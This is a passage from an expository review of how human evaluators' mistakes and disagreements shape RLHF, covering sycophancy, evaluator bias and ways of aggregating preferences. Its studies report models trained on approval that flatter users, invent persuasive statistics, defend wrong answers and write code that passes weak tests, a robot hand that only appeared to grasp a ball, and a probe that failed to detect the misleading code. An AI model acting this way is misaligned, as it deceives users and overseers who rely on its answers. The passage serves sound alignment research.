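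That experiment also included answers shown with the wrong prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. The evaluators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them. A bad general impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts. Asking separately about accuracy and quality, as Coyne and others recommend, therefore doesn't guarantee that people will judge them separately.

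Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of perceived quality. Cohere also used preference scores, but with a different training method. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Agreement with the user

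When a user states a belief, a model can please them by agreeing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether the evaluators in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons preferred replies that agreed with the user. They described each pair of replies by 23 features, including whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the evaluator's choice.

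The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in data it had not been fitted to. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what could be predicted. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Evaluators were more likely to choose a reply that agreed with the user, even when the replies were equal in truthfulness and other measured qualities.

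The evaluators in this dataset wrote the users' messages themselves, so the beliefs in those messages were often their own. A preference for agreement could mean that evaluators enjoy flattery or that they mark a reply as correct when it matches what they already think, and the regression can't distinguish between the two. In the second case, an evaluator who believes the shadow theory and asks how to explain it to a child may honestly judge a correction to be a mistake.

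Later work suggests that the effect is smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets.

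A small preference can still matter a great deal once a model trains on it.

### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step mathematically. It considers prompts that state or imply a false belief, and defines a model's sycophancy as the average extent to which its answers endorse that belief. This definition excludes mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user.

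Suppose that every answer either endorses the false belief or doesn't, and that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/*β*). The change in the probability of agreeing is then

change = *p*(1 − *p*) · (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The starting model's probability of agreeing with the false belief |
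| *m*₁ | The average of exp(score/*β*) over the starting model's agreeing answers |
| *m*₀ | The same average over its other answers |
| *Z* | *p* · *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *m*₀ |

Sycophancy increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. Suppose a parent writes that the Earth's shadow causes the phases and asks for help explaining this. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the parent 80% of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correction. A Bradley–Terry model would fit this gap if evaluators chose agreement 52.5% of the time. At a *β* of 0.1, agreement rises from 20% to 40%. At InstructGPT's 0.02, it would rise to 97%, although real training should stop well short of this optimum.

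The factor *p*(1 − *p*) gives some protection to a model that already knows the answer. If the model agrees with the parent only once in 1,000 answers, the same score gap at a *β* of 0.1 raises this to fewer than three in 1,000. Stronger optimisation weakens this protection, and at a *β* of 0.02 the model would agree with the parent in 13% of answers.

Because the scores appear in an exponent, a few very high ones can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, 90% of agreeing answers score −0.1, and the other 10% score 0.3. Agreement then scores lower than correction on average. Gentle training, at a *β* of 1, makes the model less sycophantic, but stronger training, at 0.1, makes it more sycophantic because the rare, highly persuasive agreeing answers dominate. A developer who tested only gentle training would wrongly conclude that stronger training also reduces sycophancy.

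Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the evaluators. They look only at comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects, and average the log-odds that evaluators choose the agreeing answer. If this average is positive, agreeing answers get a higher mean score, and gentle training makes the model more sycophantic. This theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and preferences that exactly fit Bradley–Terry or whichever similar formula the developer uses.

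Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose that agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth, where the error is obvious. The log-odds for the first nine pairs add up to 1.8, and the tenth pair adds −2.9. Corrections therefore get the higher mean score, although evaluators slightly favour agreement in most pairs.

When preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the theorem requires a margin for error. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fit is off by two percentage points on average, the theorem guarantees its result only when the average log-odds of evaluators choosing agreement exceed about 0.22. Evaluators would reach that threshold by choosing agreement about 55% of the time in every pair.

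Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but would still encourage many users' misconceptions.

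The researchers checked the prediction by sampling several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its counterpart trained only on demonstrations. These tests support the account of how a biased reward changes behaviour, but they don't show where the bias came from, because the researchers did not test the evaluators behind the public reward models.

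Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because she will tend to prefer answers that match her misconceptions. They did not test this. If they are right, Anthropic's arrangement is riskier than InstructGPT's, in which evaluators mostly judged strangers' prompts. But a stranger who shares a popular misconception would make the same mistake.

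Chatbot users also judge answers to their own questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes such a regression to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. That explanation fits their theory but does not test the conjecture about who should judge. Testing it would require training the same model on independent verdicts.

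### Evaluators before and after training

Training can also make the evaluators' task harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

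The researchers took small models of about 7 billion parameters, already trained on demonstrations, and trained them further with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they saw that their evaluators typically checked code by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

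The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and ten students with experience in Python. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. To make the comparison fair, they calculated this rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

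| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after | Rise in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators went from slightly better than guessing to worse than guessing. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the jury calculation implies that adding evaluators would have made the majority more accurate before training and less accurate afterwards. A majority of five such evaluators would have been right 63% of the time before training and 34% afterwards.

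Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Their comments suggest other reasons. The trained reading model invented statistics that people found convincing, and it defended wrong answers more consistently, whereas before training it sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so people relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

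In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later questioned whether ordinary RLHF caused this. They report that the code for the reading task cut off the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, after a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, some 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

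When the critics reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then supplied the full passages to both the model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy and reward rose together during training. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original.

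This is strong evidence that the original result depends on the set-up, but it doesn't identify a single cause. When the critics kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore cannot explain that pattern on its own, although the critics say in one place that it does. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or test the task-specific reward. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

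*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long articles. Lack of time is a real difficulty, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. But the critics note that the original paper never mentions these choices, and a company that trains a model to answer questions about a text would normally give it the text.

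The measurements of the evaluators are still valid, because the evaluators did have the passages. The experiment shows that a model can become more misleading when its reward depends on how an argument sounds and it has little chance to learn the right answer. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. The critics accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

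### Mistaken beliefs about what the model did

Evaluators can also be wrong about what the model did. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. Evaluators approved, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. They knew what they wanted and were mistaken only about what the hand had done.

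*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback based on what the evaluator believed. If researchers know that she thought the hand was holding the ball, they can infer from her approval that she values holding the ball. They can then reward real grasps instead of apparent ones.

In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features of behaviour, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Each feature *ω* has a value *R*(*ω*) for her. Her feedback on an observation *o*, such as a video, is

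feedback(*o*) = sum over features *ω* of *ε*(*o*, *ω*) · *R*(*ω*)

where *ε*(*o*, *ω*) is how strongly she believes the feature to be present. The real value of the behaviour has the same form, with the true strength of each feature in place of the believed one. Ordinary RLHF treats her feedback as a judgement of what really happened. Lang and Forré instead use the believed strengths to work out *R*, and then apply *R* to the true ones.

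An evaluator's scores can leave some of her values undetermined. Suppose she cares whether the hand holds the ball and whether the ball is damaged. If she believes in every video that the hand has grasped the ball and damaged it, and always gives a score of 0.4, the researchers learn only that the two values add up to 0.4. If she then sees what she believes is a grasp without damage and gives it 1, they can infer that she values a grasp at 1 and damage at −0.6. It doesn't matter whether the ball was really grasped without damage, provided the researchers know what she believed.

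Lang and Forré prove that an evaluator's feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she saw. Her beliefs may be false, but they must be varied enough to meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and that the researchers know everything about how she forms her judgements, including her beliefs, except the values themselves.

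The framework also applies to evaluators who see everything but lack the competence to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where the relevant feature is correctness. The blanket answer is similar. If OpenAI knew that an evaluator had mistaken that answer for a true explanation in simple words, it could interpret his ranking as a preference for truth and simplicity. But it would need to know which claims in each answer he believed, and which of them were true.

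Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A model of beliefs is good enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback compatible with the evaluator's real beliefs, and if its own features leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people think with. They have not tested this proposal in an experiment.

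### Mistaken beliefs about what the model can do

Dandekar and colleagues, who gave the example of the car on the cliff road, study what evaluators expect of a model rather than what they think it has just done. Their human study shows how easily these expectations change. One group of participants first watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other left more room for error.

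Participants who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driver (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

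The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks, and analysed 46 from each group. They used only the answers that people gave with the highest confidence, so the result may not extend to less confident judgements. To check that the videos had changed beliefs about the car, they asked participants what it still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the replies from those who had seen the crash as less confident in the car's safety.

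Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from one mistaken expectation. Suppose that an evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by *δ*, compared with the most useful belief she could hold. The trained agent's expected return then falls by at most

*δ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. At a *γ* of 0.9 the loss is at most 10*δ*, and at 0.99 it is at most 100*δ*. If an episode consists of a single answer, later rewards don't exist and the limit is *δ* itself.

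The proof assumes that evaluators compare single actions and never choose at random. It also assumes that the agent can learn a separate action for each situation and follows every preference. A language model meets neither condition on the agent, because its parameters are shared across prompts and training follows preferences only approximately. The paper extends the limit to several mistakes by using the largest *δ*, which seems too optimistic when two mistakes concern the same choice. For example, an evaluator who underrates the better action by 0.55 and overrates the worse one by 0.55 can choose wrongly even when their values differ by 1.

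Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent in a small grid, varying how often it moved at random and how often the simulated evaluator expected it to. Accurate expectations usually helped, but not always. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the evaluator expected this and −8.5 if she assumed it never moved at random. When it moved at random only a tenth of the time, its average return was 1.5 if she expected this and 3.1 if she assumed it never did.

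### Remedies and their limits

Each of these errors has a different source, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Error | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators cannot tell whether an answer fits the evidence | Sources to check against | A trustworthy source and time to read it |
| Evaluators lack knowledge, and trust a confident tone | Expert evaluators | Money, and experts who don't share the misconception |
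| Evaluators overlook a subtle flaw | Critiques written by AI | A critic that finds real flaws and doesn't invent them |
| Training rewards approval instead of correctness | Rewards that a program can check | A task with a thorough test |
| The reward favours agreement with false beliefs | A penalty for agreement | A way to detect both agreement and falsehood |
| Evaluators misjudge what the model did or can do | Modelling or correcting their beliefs | Knowledge of what they believe |

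The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment offers some support for supplying sources. When the critics restored the passages to the newer model and its reward model, training raised accuracy to 72% instead of leaving it near chance. Evaluators also need enough time to use a source, and those given three minutes for a long passage did not have it. Developers can save them time by marking the relevant lines, but whoever marks them may choose badly.

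Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-paid evaluators would make fewer of the errors they found, though they did not test this. Experience alone was not enough in Wen and colleagues' study, where the readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students but misjudged more than 40% of the answers before RLHF began. Unlike these readers, the people who wrote the answer key for the same passages had no time limit. By the jury calculation, expertise helps a panel most when it raises its members' accuracy above 50%. If five independent evaluators improve from 40% to 60% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 32% to 68%.

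A critique can point an evaluator to a line she would have missed. Wen and colleagues cite work on critiques by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues, and related methods in which AI systems write test cases or debate each other. They note that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most such studies did not. The evaluator must also decide whether to believe the critique. A critic trained on people's approval could learn the same confident tone that hides errors in answers.

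Automatic checks can reward a model without relying on an evaluator's approval. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on the correct answers, accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. But the reward that produced their misleading programs was also an automatic check, and it failed because it used only two simple tests. One of the resulting programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's full set. A program from the earlier model passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs from that model usually failed the evaluator's first test. A weak automatic check can therefore train a model to produce errors that get past evaluators who would otherwise catch them.

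For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making it worse. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief:

penalty = max( 0, *β* log( *m*₁ / *m*₀ ) )

In the parent's case this penalty is 0.1, exactly the advantage that agreement had, so the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. The result is the closest policy to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. The correction doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a detector that recognises implied agreement, and someone has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Papadatos and Freedman have shown that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy when a system picks the best of several answers. Nobody has measured whether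 the smallest penalty preserves more of the model's other qualities than a cruder one.

Checking a model's internal activity for signs of error may not make up for evaluators' mistakes. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own model, which had begun writing misleading programs as a result of RLHF.

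Evaluators' beliefs about the model may be easier to correct than to represent mathematically. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the model's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. For a chatbot, this might mean showing evaluators a random sample of its answers about medicine with the errors marked. The sample must be representative, because a developer could manipulate the evaluators' verdicts by showing them only the successes.

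## When evaluators disagree about what is appropriate

Someone tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate, and asks for advice. One answer tells them to talk to a doctor now, because they may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another asks them to see a doctor and adds that the doctor will surely make them feel better soon. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how evaluators who accept the same principles can choose different answers. An evaluator who puts accuracy above comfort will tend to prefer the frank answer, while one who worries more about frightening the person will tend to prefer the gentle one.

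These two evaluators could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the answers, because they weigh two good aims differently. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to do this "discretion", a term from law, where judges also have to apply conflicting principles. Discretion has limits. A third answer in their example tells the user they are certainly healthy and only need sleep. Nobody could know that from one message, so an evaluator who prefers this answer for its accuracy is mistaken.

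### Who disagrees, and about what

Researchers can study disagreements between evaluators only if they know who gave each verdict. Two public datasets record this. PRISM (2024) has feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment (2025) has comparisons by people in five countries. Movva and colleagues found preferences in both datasets, such as one for a neutral tone in PRISM, but these are averages over all the evaluators, so they don't show who disagreed.

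*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, looked closely at individual evaluators. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 360 answers to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and other mental-health problems. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

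The table gives two measures of agreement for five of the factors. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between answers. Researchers usually call a value below 0.40 poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is negative when evaluators agree less than they would by chance.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
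|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI model. One of them, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. In an interview, they said that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

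In the interviews, the experts also differed more broadly. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe answer as a failure if it was so cold that the user would close the chat. Expert C thought an answer suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm caused more disagreement than any other category, but in their own figures disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations than for either.

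The paper concludes that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not remove it. The interviews make this convincing for boundaries. The evidence is weaker for the other factors, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. The psychiatrists also agreed no better about correctness than about empathy, so they disagreed about more than appropriateness. The paper also describes its scale inconsistently. The rubric makes 5 the best score on every factor, but the analysis treats C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw more danger.

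The psychiatrists might choose the same answers in a comparison even when agreement between their ratings is low. If one person gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, but the two would never rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. RLHF usually learns from comparisons, which a constant difference in strictness does not affect.

### What a single score can cost

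Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer the gentle answer to the tired user and 30% prefer the frank one. A third, middle answer lists some common causes, says most are minor, and explains when to see a doctor. The table shows how satisfied each group would be with each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | The 70% | The 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Frank | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
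| Middle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If everyone consistently chooses the answer they like better, the gentle answer beats each of the other two by 70 to 30. A pooled reward model then ranks it first, and training can make it almost the only answer that users see. The middle answer would have satisfied people more on average and left nobody with an answer they disliked.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this kind of loss can become. They define a method's distortion as the highest average satisfaction that any policy could achieve, divided by the average that the method's policy achieves, in the worst case. In the example the ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score is *b* times that user's satisfaction with it, from 0 to 1. The larger *b* is, the more reliably people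 choose what satisfies them more. If each user gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(*b*/2) · (1 + e^(−*b*)) / (1 − e^(−*b*))

in the worst case, however many users take part. At *b* = 1 this is 1.08. At *b* = 5, when people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, it is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average. The limit rises with *b* because reliable choosers reveal less about how strongly they feel. Someone with a moderate preference and someone with an intense one both choose the same answer nearly every time.

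Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It treats training as a game in which two policies each try to produce answers that people prefer to the other's, and it looks for a mixture of answers that no rival mixture would beat on average. For large *b*, the worst case for standard RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning, even if training can move the policy any distance from the starting model. When training has to keep the policy close to that model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with *b*, and it has no upper limit if the selection of one answer for a comparison can depend on the selection of the other.

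These are worst cases, and the order can reverse in a particular case. Suppose that evaluators in the example choose with *b* = 5. The 70% only slightly prefer the gentle answer to the middle one, so they choose it 73% of the time, and it wins just 52% of those comparisons across all evaluators. The middle answer beats the frank one more often than the gentle answer does, so it gets the highest Borda count. Without a limit on how far the policy may move, standard RLHF would give the middle answer and achieve an average satisfaction of 0.8. Nash learning would give the gentle answer, which narrowly beats the middle one, and achieve 0.7.

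The framework also requires that one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's. A score of 0.8 has to represent the same amount of satisfaction for someone who wants comfort as for someone who wants candour, and evaluators' comparisons of responses don't establish that on their own.

### Juries and voting rules

A developer could instead decide openly how to combine evaluators' preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes having a jury rank the answers to each prompt. A voting rule would combine the jurors' rankings into a collective ranking, which would be used to train the reward model.

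The choice of rule matters. In an example from the paper, 23 people rank three answers:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and elects A, which then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head votes, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Because these results form a cycle, it drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and elects B.

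No rule for combining evaluators' rankings would remove every difficulty of this kind. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a collective one can meet three modest conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, deciding between two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply following one person.

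The choice of voting rule matters less in the case of the tired user. Seventy per cent of evaluators put the gentle answer first, so it wins under all three rules. The jury's size and selection matter more. The minority's view would prevail on 30% of such prompts with a single evaluator per prompt, but on only about 16% with random juries of five.

Coyne adds that developers must decide whether to give the reward model only the winner or also the share of votes. He thinks the winner alone is often enough when evaluators extend the designers' judgement, but prefers to include the share when evaluators provide evidence of a community's views.

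Conitzer and colleagues argue for research but do not report tests of these procedures. The amount of ranking the procedures would require is easier to estimate. If OpenAI had asked ten people to rank the answers to each of the reward model's 33,207 training prompts, it would have needed about 332,000 rankings.

### Predicting individual evaluators

Developers can save some of this labour by predicting how evaluators would rate answers. Conitzer and colleagues describe another procedure, in which a model learns to predict a person's rating from the prompt, the answer and facts about the person. The developer then simulates the ratings of a sample that represents everyone the system will affect, and combines them into a single reward. In a more radical version, the system simulates a vote among such a sample whenever a user asks something.

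Jury learning, which Jafari and colleagues recommend for their psychiatrists' ratings, uses a similar idea. It models individual annotators and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury. A developer building an assistant for people with chronic illnesses could give them most of the seats. If most of them wanted frankness, the jury would choose the frank answer, even though only 30% of the original evaluators preferred it. The method makes the developer's choice of judges visible, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

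Simulated ratings can also show how strongly people feel. If the simulation is accurate, averaging the ratings in the example would select the middle answer. But developers would have to collect personal information about evaluators, and the model might predict stereotyped views for elderly patients, for example, instead of the views they hold.

### Protecting the least satisfied

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied evaluators rather than the average. In a version for groups, developers estimate a separate reward for each group and train the policy to raise the lowest one. In the example, the policy would choose the middle answer, which gives both groups 0.8.

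If the only options were the gentle and the frank answers, the policy would give each half the time. Each group's average satisfaction would then be 0.5, and the overall average would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The result would be the same if the smaller group made up 1% of the evaluators, because group size doesn't count. A small group with unusual tastes therefore has great influence if developers list it separately, and very little if they merge it with a larger one.

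### Adapting to each user

Developers could also tailor answers to each user instead of looking for one that suits everybody. If a chatbot knew that one user wanted comfort and another wanted candour, it could give each the answer they liked best, and everyone in the example would have a satisfaction of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that adapts to groups of users. A chatbot with user accounts may have access to a user's settings and earlier conversations, which can indicate the groups the user belongs to. Users usually belong to several groups, and 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations, too many to train for separately. The method therefore keeps a mixture of answers for each group, combines the mixtures that apply to a given user, and updates them all from that user's single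 comparison.

The paper proves that, with enough comparisons, every group listed in advance gets the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole. Smaller groups require more comparisons. A developer needs about ten times as many in total to reach the same accuracy for a group containing 1% of users as for one containing 10%. When the members of a group mostly share a favourite answer, the result can be close to the best possible for them.

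Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. Each person contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured satisfaction with ratings kept out of training. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, versus 1.28 with Nash learning without groups. That group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best single mixture could have given it, instead of 78%. A second test used six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings. Choosing among four coffees is very different from writing open-ended answers, so the tests show that the method can work but not how well it would work in a chatbot.

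Adaptation requires knowledge about users, which some will not want a company to have. Adaptation can also encourage sycophancy, because satisfaction in these models measures only what users like. An anxious person may like an answer that plays down a symptom and then not see a doctor.

### Evaluators who misreport

Evaluators have more reason to exaggerate when a method takes individual evaluators into account. Conitzer and colleagues imagine that two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer takes the average, the third person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

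*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two evaluators that we can describe in terms of brevity and warmth. One evaluator values only brevity and the other only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each quality, while answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both evaluators report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first evaluator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other evaluator's falls from 0.5 to 0.

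A method is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for diverse preferences, one of them MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. Under the other method, a single dishonest evaluator can in the worst case deprive the group of almost all the value it could have had.

Complete protection can also produce poor results. The researchers prove that with *k* evaluators, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average, or 2.5% for a team of forty. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can serve nearly everyone badly.

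One remedy leaves evaluators a small incentive to lie. It estimates each evaluator's reward separately, as a set of weights on known features such as brevity, and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each policy using the least favourable medians that fit the data. The upper limit on what an evaluator can gain by lying halves when each evaluator provides four times as many comparisons. These guarantees require that rewards be weighted sums of the features and that policies can combine the features freely. A language model trained on ordinary comparisons doesn't clearly meet either condition.

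Medians protect against exaggeration partly because they don't reflect how strongly people feel. For the tired user, the gentle answer has a median rating of 1 and the middle answer 0.8, so the gentle answer wins and the 30% get nothing. Averages would select the middle answer, but only if people rate honestly. If the 70% all rated the middle answer 0, its average would fall to 0.24 and the gentle answer would win again.

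### The case for pluralism

The argument so far for listening to different evaluators has been that a model should satisfy more people. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that diverse feedback could also make models more reliable. They draw on philosophers of science who regard producing knowledge as a social activity. Knowledge is often spread among many people, so a review of a company that consults only its top managers will miss what other staff know. People also notice hidden assumptions more easily when they meet a rival view. Social position affects what people notice too. Primatologists long emphasised the role of males in animal hierarchies, and the bias became clear only when more women entered the field.

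They conclude that developers should stop asking every evaluator to be neutral. Some could judge openly as liberals and others as conservatives, and their interaction would provide balance. A panel of people with varied backgrounds should write the evaluators' instructions and review disputed cases. Developers should also try several reward functions, so that minority views aren't lost through averaging.

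The examples support discussion among evaluators better than they support collecting a wider range of verdicts. The primatologists could read and answer one another, whereas evaluators who rank answers alone never learn why someone else chose differently. If their comparisons go into one reward model, nobody examines the reasons on either side. González Barman and colleagues partly recognise this, and suggest that evaluators discuss their judgements and revise them over several rounds.

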